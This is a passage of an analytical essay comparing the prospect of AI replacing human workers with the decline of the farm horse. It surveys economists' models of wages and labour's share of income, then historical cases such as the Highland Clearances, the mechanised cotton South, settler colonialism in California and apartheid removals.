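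Accepting lower pay would only delay workers' replacement by machines. Leontief compared it with cutting a horse's oats, which might keep a farmer from buying a tractor for a while. But engineers could keep improving the tractor, and a horse can't live on less and less food.

He soon looked wrong. Unemployment in the United States had risen from one business cycle to the next and passed 10 per cent in 1982, but the upward trend then ended, and the rate has mostly been far lower since. The typical worker's real pay has not collapsed, though it has grown very little since 1979.

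His own example helps to explain the failure. In the 1983 version of the switchboard story, Leontief assumed a constant number of calls, but people make far more calls once calls are cheap, or spend the savings on something else. He noticed that spending was moving towards services, but thought this would slow once services made up most of the economy. Computers in his day could also do only what a programmer could spell out, which ruled out most of nursing, selling and management. Delong points out in *What would “peak human” look like?* that every machine since the potter's wheel had needed a human brain to keep it on course, and he fears that computers may end this need.

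The forecast failed because machines still needed people, and that could change. In a talk summarised in *The economics of transformative AI*, the economist Anton Korinek says no economic law makes technology create jobs. He thinks it has created them because people were the bottleneck in production. Leontief was more cautious when he worked with detailed numbers. In *The future impact of automation on workers* (1986), he and Duchin modelled how industries supply one another and did not expect dramatic unemployment by 2000 if the transition went smoothly.

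### A useful task is not a living wage

Economists often answer Leontief with the principle of comparative advantage. A producer has a comparative advantage in a good if she gives up less of other goods to make it than anyone else does, even if someone else is better at making everything. The economic historian Joel Mokyr and two co-authors used this principle in 2015 to predict that most workers would still have useful tasks in a world of much more capable robots. DeLong replied by replacing "workers" with "horses", which produces a sentence that would have sounded just as reasonable a century ago.

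Suppose a horse can plough 1 acre a day or haul 5 ton-miles of freight (a ton-mile is one ton moved one mile), while a tractor can plough 5 acres a day or haul 50 ton-miles. The tractor is better at both jobs. But each acre ploughed means 5 fewer ton-miles hauled if the horse does the ploughing and 10 fewer if the tractor does, so the horse has a comparative advantage in ploughing.

A farmer owns a horse and a tractor. He has three acres to plough every day, and his neighbours will pay for any hauling he has time to do. If the tractor does all the ploughing, it finishes in three-fifths of the day and hauls 20 ton-miles in the time left. If the horse ploughs one acre, the tractor finishes the other two in two-fifths of the day and hauls 30 ton-miles. The horse therefore adds 10 ton-miles a day, twice what it could haul by itself. If the horse costs nothing to keep, the farmer should keep it.

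But a horse has to be fed, stabled and cared for. If hauling pays 10 cents a ton-mile, the horse earns the farmer $1 a day, so he gains by keeping it if its upkeep costs 80 cents a day and loses if it costs $1.20. Suppose more tractors come into the district and push the price of hauling down to 6 cents. The horse then earns only 60 cents a day, so the farmer loses money even if upkeep costs 80 cents. The horse is as strong as before and still has a comparative advantage in ploughing, but its earnings have fallen below the upkeep threshold, the cost of keeping a worker or animal alive and fit for work.

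Tractors can also lower the threshold by making feed cheaper. Cheaper feed slowed the decline of America's horses but did not stop it. AI might likewise make food and housing cheaper, so a lower wage in dollars would not necessarily leave anyone hungry. Workers become worse off if their pay falls faster than their cost of living.

Comparative advantage therefore guarantees everyone some useful task, but not a living wage. Another difference between people and horses is that a farmer has to feed his horse, whereas an employer can pay someone less than she needs to live on if she has savings, a pension or a family to support her. Only people with other income could keep working at such wages indefinitely.

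### If machines can do every job

In *What About The Horses?*, Tabarrok (2025) argues that workers will do better than horses partly because people and AI are imperfect substitutes. An AI system that can replace ten software engineers is a perfect substitute for people only if it can also replace ten mechanics, ten piano teachers and ten workers in any other job. If it can replace a thousand engineers but only two economists, there are gains from having people and AI specialise, and more AI lets each person produce more. He says engines were about 100 times better than horses at everything, so horses had nothing to specialise in.

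That overstates what early tractors could do, since they needed decades of improvement before they could do all of a farm horse's work. In the farmer's case, the horse can still be replaced even though the tractor is only five times better at ploughing, compared with ten times better at hauling. Tabarrok accepts that producing more does not always mean earning more, because AI could make the things people produce so abundant that their prices collapse.

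He is more convincing about tools. A farmer can drive a tractor and a horse can't, so farmers still make a living although food has become very cheap. Workers have also faced competition from a fast-growing number of perfect substitutes, other people, but wages rose because technology and investment grew faster. But this argument depends on tools that need a user. As machines that run themselves improve, investors have less reason to buy machines that need an operator.

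Tabarrok worries most about fairly expensive robots with roughly human intelligence, because they could take many jobs without making the economy much richer or speeding up invention.

In the model in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), AI's effect on workers depends on how easily it can replace them. The paper measures this with a number, σ, which is higher when AI can replace labour more easily and infinite when the two are perfect substitutes. More AI reduces labour's share of national income if σ is above 1, but it reduces the wage only if σ is above 1/α, where α is the share of income that goes to physical capital such as buildings and ordinary machines.

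If that share is a third, the second threshold is 3. At a σ of 2, more AI would raise workers' pay but give them a smaller share of a larger total. Tabarrok reports that σ is just under 2 for replacing less educated workers with more educated ones. If AI replaced people no more easily than that, wages would rise. Nobody knows what σ will be for future AI, but it will rise if developers succeed in building systems that can do any job.

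Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, an essay for Epoch AI, considers the extreme case, in which AGI can replace people at every task, including physical ones. He uses a standard formula for an economy's output:

Y = A · L^a · K^b

Here Y is output, A is the level of technology, L is labour and K is capital, such as factories and roads. In a competitive market, a worker earns what one more worker would add to output, which is a · A · L^(a−1) · K^b. Since a is less than 1, this amount falls as L grows. If AI systems count as labour, a billion of them affect pay the same way as a billion immigrants who arrive without tools.

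With a at 0.6 and b at 0.4, for example, a hundredfold increase in labour would cut wages by 84 per cent if nothing else changed. If capital also grew a hundredfold, wages would return to their original level. Barnett thinks AI could grow faster than capital at first, because the world's computing power doubles every few years, while doubling the American railway network would be a huge job. But AI could also speed up construction and invention. He finds it plausible that wages would hold steady or even rise for many years.

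He is more pessimistic about the long run, because investment cannot create more land. If the exponents are 0.6 for labour, 0.3 for capital and 0.1 for land, a hundredfold increase in both labour and capital would lower wages by 37 per cent. Better technology could make up for this, but not for ever. Productivity growth of 1 per cent a year for 30,000 years would multiply output by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

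Before the Industrial Revolution, growing populations pushed wages down towards subsistence. Wages could not stay below that level for long, because starvation reduced the number of workers. AI would remove this floor, because AI systems could keep competing at any wage that covered their running costs. Their owners might also outbid people for the land needed to grow food.

Barnett guesses that wages have about a 1 in 3 chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. These numbers do not come from the formula. The argument from physical limits also gives little support to the 20-year estimate, since he thinks those limits are still far off. If wages do fall that far within 20 years, it will be because AI systems multiplied faster than factories and inventions did.

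In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) reaches a milder conclusion. He separates "bottleneck" work, without which growth would stall (such as producing energy), from "accessory" work, which can stay the same size while everything else grows (such as fine dining). As computing power expands, machines take on all the bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people. Some accessory work may remain entirely human because the computing power needed to automate it is more valuable elsewhere.

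A worker's wage then depends on the cost of the computing that could replace her. If software can do an hour of a bookkeeper's work for $15 of computing, nobody has to pay her more than $15, and employers who want to save on computing will bid her wage up to about that. Similarly, a horse could plough a fifth as much in a day as a tractor, so its work was worth at most a fifth of a tractor's daily rent to a farmer who could rent a second tractor. Workers' wages stop growing while the economy keeps growing, and labour's share of income approaches zero. Restrepo writes that "no one would notice" if half the population stopped working.

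Yet Restrepo argues that total wages would end up higher than before AGI. Suppose 1 per cent of workers moved to a zone without AI and produced what they used to. If that raised total output, a perfectly competitive economy would already have moved them, so they must earn at least as much where they are as they would in the zone. But a real zone would need land and energy, and Restrepo admits that the argument fails if AI uses a finite resource that workers also need. This happens in Barnett's long-run scenario, so much of their disagreement is about land and energy.

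Some workers can also lose a lot even when the total rises. In Restrepo's model, if computing power is plentiful and the speed of automation depends on invention, a worker's pay drops suddenly when AI becomes able to do the last of her tasks. Another worker may earn very high pay for a few years because her job happened to be harder to automate.

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models how wages might change as machines take over human work. It divides work into small tasks and ranks them by how much computing a machine needs to do each one. Adding up a column of numbers needs very little, while walking on two legs over rough ground needs a lot. Automation starts with the easiest tasks and moves up the ranking. If there is a limit to how difficult human tasks can be, as the finite brain suggests, machines will eventually be able to do them all and wages will collapse.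 If there is no limit, and enough very hard tasks remain, wages can rise for ever.

Wages can also collapse before machines have learned everything. At first, automation makes the economy more productive, and people are scarce because so many tasks still require them. Later, too few of those tasks are left to occupy everyone. Some people have to work at tasks that machines also do, and competition pulls everyone's wage down to what a machine would earn. Korinek and Suh simulated four scenarios:

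| Scenario | Progress of automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Machines learn a constant fraction of tasks each period but never all of them | Rise along with output |
| Baseline AGI | Machines can do everything within 20 years | Collapse as full automation approaches |
| Aggressive AGI | Machines can do everything within 5 years | Collapse sooner |
| Early burst | Machines learn many tasks quickly, but a long tail of hard ones remains | Collapse, then recover |

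The recovery in the last scenario comes from investment in machines. Once there are enough of them, the tasks that only people can do become the scarce part of production again. That later recovery would not help workers pay rent in the meantime. The 5- and 20-year periods come from a guess Geoffrey Hinton made in 2023, so the scenarios are illustrations rather than forecasts.

### Will people keep paying for human work?

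Even if machines could do every job, humans might keep some of them, because customers may prefer a person. Korinek and Suh use the term "nostalgic jobs" for work that a society reserves for humans, perhaps that of priests and judges. In their model, enough of these jobs can keep wages growing even when full automation is possible. Tabarrok argues more broadly that people will own the AI systems and spend much of the gain on things other people make. He observes that Google has saved its users a huge amount of research time, and that they spend more of the resulting income on restaurants and health care than on Google.

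The economist Brian Albrecht develops this idea in Economic Forces' *You are not a horse* (2026), using Leontief's own method of tracing a purchase back through its supply chain. The price of a cup of coffee pays a barista, but also a roaster, a trucker, a farmer and the people who built the truck. Demand for human labour would vanish only if every step in the supply chain of every product anyone buys stopped using people.

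The figures Albrecht cites do not yet show this happening. In the industries that buy the most software for their size, workers receive 67 per cent of the income, compared with 55 per cent in the industries that buy the least. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics expects total employment to grow by 5.2 million between 2024 and 2034, and the number of software developers to grow by 17.9 per cent, although their work is directly exposed to AI. But Albrecht admits that the forecast could be completely wrong. Even if it is right, pay can fall while the number of jobs grows.

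Americans spent most of their money on goods in 1929. They now spend about two-thirds of it on services, where workers get a larger share of the proceeds. Albrecht cites an estimate that rising incomes, rather than changing prices, explain more than 75 per cent of shifts like this one. If so, people buy more services mainly because they are richer, and AI could make them richer still. In experiments he also cites, learning that others could not have the same artwork raised its value to buyers by 44 per cent if a human had made it and by 21 per cent if AI had.

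He then calculates how low labour's share of income could go. Suppose AI takes over 85 per cent of the economy completely. The remaining 15 per cent of spending goes on things like elder care, teaching, surgery and live performance, and at least 30 per cent of that money pays human workers. Labour's share is then at least

0.15 × 0.30 = 0.045

or 4.5 per cent. Albrecht calls this the lowest possible bound, but it is only as solid as the two numbers he chose. If human-made services attracted 5 per cent of spending, and 20 per cent of that went to workers, labour would receive 1 per cent.

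A share of income is also different from a wage. According to *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026), American workers received 58.4 per cent of national income in 2019. If their share fell to 4.5 per cent, the economy would have to be 13 times as large for them to earn the same total. They would earn more than twice as much as before in an economy 30 times as large, but only about 15 per cent as much in one that had doubled. The calculation also doesn't show how the money would be divided among workers, and a few famous surgeons and singers might take most of it.

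Albrecht defines "becoming horses" as demand for human labour falling to zero. This definition is too strict, because workers would be in serious trouble long before demand for their labour reached zero. Even horses don't meet it, since people still pay to ride them and watch them race.

He is right, though, that wages can rise while labour's share falls. *Resolving the automation paradox* estimates that further automation would currently have both effects in the United States, but it might reduce wages in some sectors and increase inequality.

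The economist Philip Trammell doubts that a taste for human work will keep labour's share high. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), he starts with a case in which it would. He imagines people who can get ten times as much satisfaction from machine-made goods as from human performances, but eventually have enough goods. Someone with warehouses full of cars, clothes and fine food would rather have one concert ticket than twice as many warehouses. As machines made goods more plentiful, such people would spend a growing share of their income on performers, until labour received nearly all of it.

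Trammell then explains why this is unlikely. Many other things will stay scarce, including beaches, historical artefacts and products under patent. Spending on armies and lawyers may grow without limit because each side wants to outspend the other. The rich may compete for status by owning the most capital, which will take no human workers to produce once machines build the machines.

Time also limits demand for human services. People who spend an evening at a concert can't spend it on something else, so if machines provide much better entertainment, they may turn down even a free concert by human musicians. Restrepo similarly doubts that people would insist on a human therapist if the alternative knew them perfectly, never got tired and had the skill of a team of experts.

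Trammell puts most weight on new products. Original Coca-Cola had more than half of the American soda market in 1940 and has less than a fifth now. Many people still like it, but they have far more drinks to choose from. He suggests that an economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have predicted that songs would one day dominate the economy, because people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts. But people went on to invent cars and smartphones. AI could invent new products much faster than people did.

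American data partly support Trammell's side. Spending moved towards services, as Albrecht says, but labour's share of national income still fell by more than nine percentage points between 1987 and 2019. Trammell cites research which found that richer Americans spend more of their budgets on labour-intensive products, but that labour's share fell anyway because firms kept finding new uses for capital. He concedes that people may always prefer to watch humans play football, though the market for football supports few players.

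A small share of income could still mean a good wage. Trammell points out that Italians earn only a small part of the world's income, yet they earn more than they would if they were the only people on Earth. He and Albrecht could therefore both be right, since labour could receive a tiny share of an enormous economy while most workers earned more than they do today. Workers would do worse if machines and people needed the same land.

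### Living without wages

People whose labour is worthless are not necessarily poor. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect full automation to make wages collapse but leave most people much better off, because wages are only one source of income. The essay appeared on the website of Mechanize, a company with a stake in automation, but the distinction between low wages and poverty is sound. Barnett had earlier named investments, government welfare and charity as ways people might live comfortably after AGI, though he did not rule out that they could lose their wealth to expropriation or violent revolution.

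Someone who needs $30,000 a year and earns 5 per cent on her savings can stop working once she has $600,000. If AI raised returns to 10 per cent, $300,000 would be enough. But no rate of return helps people with no savings, and the poorer half of the population owns almost nothing. Delong asks what would happen to people without property if, like horses, they became worth less to an employer than their upkeep costs.

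Leontief proposed sharing out both work and income. People would work shorter hours, take longer holidays and retire earlier. He warned that raising hourly pay to make up for the lost hours would defeat the purpose, because it would give employers another reason to buy machines. The extra income therefore had to come from outside the labour market, as social security and unemployment insurance already did. He joked in 1983 that if horses had been able to vote, Congress could have kept 20 million of them at pasture and charged it to the defence budget.

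Restrepo suggests paying everyone a dividend from the income that computing generates, or treating computing as a public resource, like land. Either should be affordable if AI makes the economy as rich as he expects. But a government could stop paying the dividend without losing any work, whereas an employer who stops paying wages loses the work he wants done.

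## What happened to people whose labour was not wanted?

Landlords in the Scottish Highlands, cotton planters in the American South and settlers in many colonies all had power over people whose work they did not want, or had stopped wanting. The questions in each case are what the group had been useful for, what changed, what those in power then did, and what limited them. The Highlands and the South are especially informative because the same class of owners dealt with the same communities before and after the change.

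### The Highland Clearances

In the eighteenth century, manufacturers needed alkali to bleach linen and make soap and glass. One source was kelp, made by burning seaweed. Families on the west coast of Scotland cut the seaweed from rocks at low tide, even at midnight, carried it up the beach on their backs and burned it in stone-lined pits. Warde's *Tiree* traces how this trade affected one Hebridean island and its owner, the Duke of Argyll.

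From 1771 the Duke tried to merge Tiree's small farms into a few large ones for crops or sheep. His tenants resisted, because the surplus families would have had to emigrate or move to planned fishing villages. But the price of kelp rose from £2 a ton around 1750 to £8 during the American war and £20 in 1810, by which time war and import duties had cut supplies of rival alkalis. Around 1790 the Duke began to see that small tenants who made kelp could pay more rent than large farms, and he reversed his policy. He now planned to clear the inland farms but keep the people, on shoreline crofts too small to support a family without other work. The tenants paid £852 in rent from barley and whisky in 1770–71, and £2,606, all of it in kelp, in 1805–06. The kelp makers gained little, because the price they received barely moved.

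The Highland Clearances were evictions across the Scottish Highlands, mostly between 1750 and 1860. Many landlords moved tenants out of the glens to make room for sheep, but at first few wanted them to leave the country. According to *Highland Clearances*, until the 1820s landlords wanted cheap or nearly free labour in new crofting townships.

Emigration threatened to drain those pools. A local judge counted 5,391 Highlanders sailing for America between 1801 and 1803. Landlords petitioned for a law to stop them, and Parliament passed the Passenger Vessels Act in 1803. It limited the number of passengers on each ship and required better food and hygiene. Emigrant ships badly needed such rules, but the rules also raised fares. A passage to Canada had cost £3 or £4, and some now cost £10 or more, which few labourers could afford.

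The Earl of Selkirk, who was settling Highlanders in Canada, thought many landlords misunderstood their own interests. In *On Emigration and the State of the Highlands*, he points out that kelp-making lasted only a few weeks a year. To keep enough workers for it, a landlord had to let land to them for less than it was worth, and he would probably have done better to pay full wages and charge full rents. The middlemen and estate managers who ran the kelp business gained most from low wages. A difference of 10 or 15 shillings a ton was a large part of their profit, and they opposed emigration with "a zeal approaching to fury". Landlords, who were often away, relied on their advice.

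Selkirk also mentions that the landlords wanted army recruits and took pride in having a large clan. Some had accepted less than half the market rent for years to keep their tenants. Selkirk had an interest in making emigration look good for everyone, but he knew the landlords well. His account suggests that usefulness was only one of their reasons for keeping tenants, and that the powerful can be wrong about whom they need.

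After the wars with France, the government sharply cut the duty on barilla, a Spanish plant that yields alkali when burned, and abolished the salt tax, which had discouraged the manufacture of artificial soda. James Muspratt, a chemical manufacturer in Liverpool, began making soda on an industrial scale. The price of kelp fell to just above £9 a ton by 1823, £7 in 1825 and £3 13s by 1828. Tiree's minister recalled in 1840 that the island had once made about 500 tons of kelp a year, and that the work had employed at least half its adults in the season. The island had made none since 1837.

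The crofters still lived on the shore where the landlords had put them, and the land there could not feed them. Landlords who had tried to keep people from leaving now evicted them and sometimes paid their fares. The potato blight of 1846 gave landlords a further reason to remove them. In 1851 John Gordon of Cluny, who owned South Uist and Barra, shipped well over a thousand tenants to Canada, some by force. A charity, the Highland and Island Emigration Society, helped about 5,000 people reach Australia between 1852 and 1857. Its critics said it made clearance easier for the landlords.

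Tenants, courts and charities put some limits on what landlords could do. In 1813 people in the Strath of Kildonan held up a clearance for more than six weeks and won concessions. Patrick Sellar, who carried out evictions for the same estate, stood trial for culpable homicide in 1816, but the jury acquitted him. Because the government delivered oatmeal and charities acted quickly during the famine, far fewer people died than in Ireland. Crofters got legal protection against eviction only in 1886, after most of the evictions were over.

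Tiree fits the claim that people's treatment depends on their usefulness. Its owners wanted fewer people before the kelp boom and more during it, while the landlords' legal power hardly changed. The claim fits less well after the boom. The famine and the removals that followed it came nearly two decades after the worst fall in kelp prices, and many landlords were also deep in debt. The crofters also occupied land that might have earned more without them, so the landlords had a reason to remove them besides the lack of work.

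### Paternalism in the cotton South

After the American Civil War, Southern landowners no longer owned their workers but still needed them to plant, weed and pick cotton. Supervising people scattered across large fields was expensive, and a worker who left before the harvest was hard to replace. In *Paternalism in Agricultural Labor Contracts in the U.S. South*, Alston and Ferrie (1993) describe the landowners' solution as an unwritten contract in which workers gave faithful service in return for things they could not buy.

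The most important of these was protection from violence, according to the publisher's description of a later book by Alston and Ferrie (1999). A black sharecropper in Mississippi in 1930 could not vote or expect much help from the police or the courts. A powerful landlord might keep him out of jail or protect him from a mob. He therefore had a strong reason to work hard without supervision and to stay where he was.

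Workers valued this exchange only because they lacked civil rights. If the sheriff had protected everyone, nobody would have needed a landlord's protection, and workers with old-age pensions would have depended less on a landlord's kindness. Landowners therefore had a reason to oppose both. The arrangement resembled a protection racket, although a landlord could profit from the danger without having caused it.

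Alston and Ferrie (1985), in *Labor Costs, Paternalism, and Loyalty in Southern Agriculture*, examined the politics of federal old-age and unemployment insurance, state pensions and state aid to mothers in the 1930s. They found the evidence consistent with their theory that Southern legislators resisted welfare to keep farm labour cheap and dependent. Southern Democrats chaired many important committees because they faced little competition at home and served for decades. The Social Security Act of 1935 excluded farm workers and domestic servants from its insurance schemes. Congress also dropped a requirement that state pensions be large enough for a decent and healthy life.

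The exclusion of farm workers is weaker evidence than it looks, because the Treasury had also asked for it, saying contributions would be hard to collect from them. The change over time is more important evidence. Once machines could harvest the cotton, landowners had no economic reason to offer paternalism, and Southern congressmen let welfare programmes grow in ways that suited them. The theory predicts this, but the civil rights movement was also transforming Southern politics in those years.

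International Harvester began commercial production of its mechanical cotton picker in 1948. *Machinery Has Completely Taken Over* (Heinicke and Grove, 2008) measured how quickly growers adopted it.

The average state in the Mississippi Delta region was harvesting a tenth of its cotton by machine by 1953 and nine-tenths 14 years later. The south-eastern states started around 1960 and took only nine years.

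Planters still needed workers after they bought mechanical cotton pickers, because people had to thin and weed the crop by hand. A planter who sent a family away in October would be short of workers in June. Chemical weedkillers gradually took over that job too, much as the Farmall tractor had taken over the farm horse's remaining work. Some planters mechanised slowly out of loyalty to their workers. *Better Opportunities or Worse?* (Grove and Heinicke, 2003) cites a report from the 1950s that certain plantation owners would not dismiss their workers, and bought machines only as people left or died.

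### Did the workers leave first?

Several scholars think cotton-picking machines mostly replaced workers who had already left. In *The Second Great Emancipation*, Holley (2000) argues that farm workers moved away from the Delta for better opportunities, and that the mechanical picker then allowed cotton growing to continue. He attributes 60 per cent of the fall in harvest work to higher industrial wages and 40 per cent to machines. Willis Peterson and Yoav Kislev had earlier attributed 79 per cent to wages and 21 per cent to machines. Planters in the 1950s often said that machines had not displaced a single family.

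The real rate paid for picking cotton fell by 31 per cent between 1949 and 1964, about twice as fast as the price of cotton. Growers' need for pickers must therefore have been falling faster than the number of people willing to pick. If workers had been leaving faster than growers could do without them, growers would have had to pay more to get the cotton in.

Grove and Heinicke estimated the causes for 12 states over those years. They included machine costs, outside wages, cotton prices, yields and government programmes, whereas the earlier studies had compared only machines with industrial wages. In their preferred models, cheaper machines explain about half or more of the decline in hand-picking. Outside wages explain at most 26 per cent in any of their models, and that figure comes from one built like Peterson and Kislev's, in which machines explain only 10 per cent. The results therefore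 depend a good deal on the model. Grove and Heinicke reject the one built like Peterson and Kislev's because it assumes that the size of the crop doesn't affect how many pickers a grower wants.

Government policy also reduced the need for workers. In 1956–58 and 1964, the federal Soil Bank programme paid farmers to plant grass instead of cotton, and in those years hand-picking fell more than one and a half times as fast as usual. The government also paid for research into mechanisation, but gave displaced workers almost no help.

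These estimates are about picking and don't measure migration. Someone who lost a harvest job might have gone to Chicago, moved to the nearest town or stayed put without work. In an earlier study, Heinicke attributed at most a quarter of black migration in the 1950s to the mechanical picker alone. Holley's account probably fits the 1940s better, when war factories drew workers north before any grower could buy a commercial picker. After 1949, the push from the farms seems to have been stronger.

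### Votes as well as machines

Greta de Jong, a historian of the rural South, describes a harsher push in the 1960s. Southern leaders, she writes in *Who Lost the War on Poverty?* (2016), restricted access to welfare and did little about unemployment, hoping that jobless black workers would leave and take their votes with them. *The Man Don’t Need Me Anymore*, a chapter of her book on the period, adds a financial motive, which was that the families who had grown rich from the workers’ labour would not have to support them if they left. By the mid-1960s, according to the chapter, these policies had forced hundreds of thousands of African Americans out of the region.

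This seems to contradict Alston and Ferrie, who say that Southern politicians stopped resisting welfare once the harvest was mechanised. Both accounts could be right, because a congressman could vote for a programme while officials in his home county paid out as little as they could. Withholding aid could also serve opposite purposes, since a worker without a pension in the 1930s had to stay on good terms with his landlord, while a worker with neither a landlord nor a welfare cheque in the 1960s had to move away.

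Machines allowed planters to manage without these workers, and voting rights help to explain why anyone cared where the workers went. The share of eligible black people in Mississippi who were registered to vote rose from about 7 per cent in 1964 to about 60 per cent by 1967, after the Voting Rights Act. In counties with a black majority, former sharecroppers could now hope to choose the sheriff. Landlords also evicted people for joining the civil rights movement, even those who picked cotton well.

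The two causes reinforced each other. In 1940, a planter who evicted a good worker for registering to vote would have lost part of his harvest, but once he owned a machine he lost very little. To separate the effects properly, a researcher would have to compare counties that mechanised equally but had different numbers of potential black voters.

The federal government limited what local leaders could do. It enforced voting rights and paid for projects such as the Tufts-Delta Health Center in Mississippi, which trained former farm labourers as nurses, social workers and administrators. Local politicians and businessmen fought these projects, many of which later lost their funding.

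Black Southerners may have benefited in the long run when planters no longer needed their labour. Grove and Heinicke, drawing on Alston and Ferrie, suggest that mechanisation weakened the planters' reason for blocking civil rights. The economic historian Gavin Wright argues that Southern politicians had earlier withheld education from people who might otherwise have left, which served the same purpose as the Passenger Vessels Act. But the benefits came slowly and unevenly, and parts of the old cotton belt are still among the poorest places in rural America.

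### Settlers who wanted the land

Highland landlords and Southern planters had once needed the people they later tried to remove. The anthropologist and historian Patrick Wolfe studied colonies where, he argued, the newcomers mainly wanted land and had never depended on native labour. He called this settler colonialism. The settlers came to stay and wanted to replace the people already there, whereas in other colonies a small number of officials and merchants lived off the work of a large native population.

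An employer loses labour when a worker dies, but a settler who wants a valley may gain when its inhabitants die or leave. In *Settler colonialism and the elimination of the native*, Wolfe (2006) therefore expected settler colonies to tend towards the "elimination of the native". He distinguished this from genocide, although it has sometimes taken that form. Elimination can also mean driving people away, or taking their children and raising them as settlers, so that no separate people remains to claim the land. He described invasion as "a structure not an event" because the pressure to eliminate continues after the first conquest.

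Wolfe saw the same logic in American ideas about race. Whites classed almost anyone with a known African ancestor as black, which gave owners more workers under slavery. They often required a minimum share of native ancestry to count someone as an Indian, which left fewer people with a claim to land.

The Mississippi Delta shows both kinds of treatment. The land had belonged to the Choctaw, among others, but David Cohn, a writer from the Delta, described it as belonging to nobody until planters settled it and had enslaved people cultivate it (recounted in Zwiers 2025, *Settler Colonialism as a Structure?*). The United States removed most of the Choctaw in the 1830s because planters wanted their land, and the planters brought in enslaved people for their labour. Wolfe's distinction between land and labour explains why the two groups were wronged so differently in the same place.

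### California

Sherburne Cook, who studied the population history of California, estimated that about 310,000 native people lived there when Spanish missionaries arrived in 1769. The missions needed workers to grow food, herd cattle and build, and soldiers brought back many who ran away. By 1846, when the United States invaded, perhaps 150,000 native people remained. Disease caused most of the decline. The missions crowded people together and exposed them to new infections, and deaths there regularly outnumbered births. In 1833 an epidemic, probably of malaria, killed perhaps 20,000 people in the Central Valley, most of them far from any mission.

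The discovery of gold in 1848 changed what newcomers to California wanted. More than 200,000 people arrived within about four years, and they wanted the rivers and valleys where native people fished and gathered acorns. In 1851 the governor told the legislature to expect a "war of extermination". By 1870 only about 30,000 native people remained.

The historian Benjamin Madley, in *An American Genocide* (2016), counted between 9,492 and 16,094 native Californians killed by vigilantes, militias and soldiers from 1846 to 1873. That is roughly 8 to 13 per cent of the 120,000 fall in population. Madley regards his count as a minimum because many killings went unrecorded. Cook's earlier figure was about 4,500. On either count, disease and hunger killed far more people than guns did.

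But disease and violence were connected. Miners muddied the salmon rivers, and ranchers' cattle ate the plants that people gathered. Families who had fled into the hills to escape a militia were cold and hungry, so they were more likely to die of an infection. Violence and hunger also reduced births, a loss that no count of killings includes.

California's change from missions to gold mines partly supports Wolfe. The Native population halved over 77 years when the newcomers wanted labour, then fell by four-fifths in 24 years when most newcomers wanted land. There were also far more American settlers than Spanish and Mexican ones, which could explain part of the difference.

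Californians also kept using native labour after 1850. A state law that year let white people take custody of native children and make them work without pay. Courts could hand over adults convicted of vagrancy to anyone who paid their fines. Estimates of the number forced to work under this system range from about 10,000 to 20,000. Raiders killed parents to sell their children. The demand for workers caused some of the violence that Wolfe's theory would explain by the demand for land.

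Little restrained the settlers. Federal officials negotiated 18 treaties that would have reserved land for native people, but the Senate refused to ratify them in 1852. The army and a few reservations gave some native people refuge, though soldiers also took part in massacres.

### Colonies that used native labour

Englert's *Settlers, workers, and the logic of accumulation by dispossession* (2020) argues that settlers have both eliminated and exploited native people, sometimes going from one to the other, so elimination does not set settler colonies apart. His examples in *What is at Stake in the Study of Settler Colonialism?* (Developing Economics, 2020) include Algeria, South Africa and Mexico, where settlers relied heavily on native workers. In his view, settler colonies are alike in that settlers of all classes help dispossess native people and then fight one another over the proceeds.

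The choice of cases makes Wolfe's theory look stronger than it is. Schayegh (2024), in *Settler colonial studies*, explains that Wolfe's followers mostly count a country as a settler colony only if the settlers became a majority and gained independence, which leaves the United States, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and perhaps Israel. Cases chosen by how completely settlers replaced natives will naturally support a theory that settlers replace natives. Most historians also include colonies in which settlers remained a privileged minority. Some Indigenous scholars add that the theory treats what settlers intended as if they had achieved it, since native peoples survived and have won back some land and rights.

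South Africa shows that taking people's land can be a way of getting their labour. The Natives Land Act of 1913 left the African majority with about 7 per cent of the country, later raised to about 13 per cent. Families who could no longer support themselves by farming had to send men to the mines or work for white farmers. The government restricted where Africans could live, so that they could work in white areas without settling there.

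In 1967, a South African government circular told officials that Africans who had become unfit for work, or whom employers no longer needed, should leave white areas for the "homelands" reserved for them. It listed the old, the disabled and mothers with small children among these people. This made a strict form of the usefulness rule official policy. One research project estimated that the authorities forcibly moved about 3.5 million people between 1960 and 1983, for this and other reasons. But the white economy still depended on millions of other black workers, and their strikes later helped to end apartheid.

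### Having something that others want

In each of these cases, the people removed had something the powerful wanted or feared. Crofters and native Californians occupied land. Black Southerners owned little land but were about to gain votes. None of the cases shows what happens to people who are merely useless, and in the worst of them, most of the newcomers had never needed the native Californians. Having something that others want may be more dangerous than having nothing to offer them.

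If so, people without economic value to outsiders should be fairly safe until the outsiders find a use for what those people have. Schayegh describes something like this in the Arctic and the Amazon. Outsiders had left parts of both regions relatively untouched, but after the Second World War companies and governments came for oil, minerals and places to build dams. The increased value of the land to outsiders was enough to put the native people under pressure, even though they were no less useful as workers than before.

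Distance had also protected these people, so the comparison is imperfect. It still suggests a different danger from the one Harari describes, in which elites lose interest in a useless class. People replaced by AI would still occupy land, use electricity and perhaps vote. An owner of machines who did not want their work might well want their land, as Barnett's analysis of wages also implies.

Slavery shows that being needed can be just as dangerous as not being needed. In 1860 nearly four million enslaved people lived in the United States, and the cotton economy depended on their labour. Owners therefore wanted them alive, but still whipped them and sold their children. Needing their labour also gave owners a reason to hunt down those who escaped.

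Even the protection of enslaved people's lives depended partly on how easily owners could buy replacements. Slave traders landed about a million Africans in Jamaica and shipped some of them on to other colonies, but only about 311,000 enslaved people were living in Jamaica when Britain abolished slavery in 1834. Many Jamaican planters had found it cheaper to buy a new adult than to raise a child, the same calculation that led American farmers to stop breeding horses. Traders landed fewer than 400,000 Africans in what became the United States, but the enslaved population there grew rapidly, both before and after Congress banned imports in 1808.

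Prices explain only part of this contrast. Sugar work was deadlier than cotton work, and tropical diseases killed many people. Jamaica's enslaved population kept shrinking after Britain banned the slave trade in 1807, even though replacements became scarce and owners had more reason to keep workers alive.

Highland landlords, Southern planters and slave owners tried to stop workers they needed from leaving. Being needed helps a worker much more if she can refuse to work. After emancipation, many Jamaicans left the sugar estates for their own small farms, and planters who could no longer force them to stay brought in indentured workers from India.

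## Why have some groups without economic use been protected and others not?

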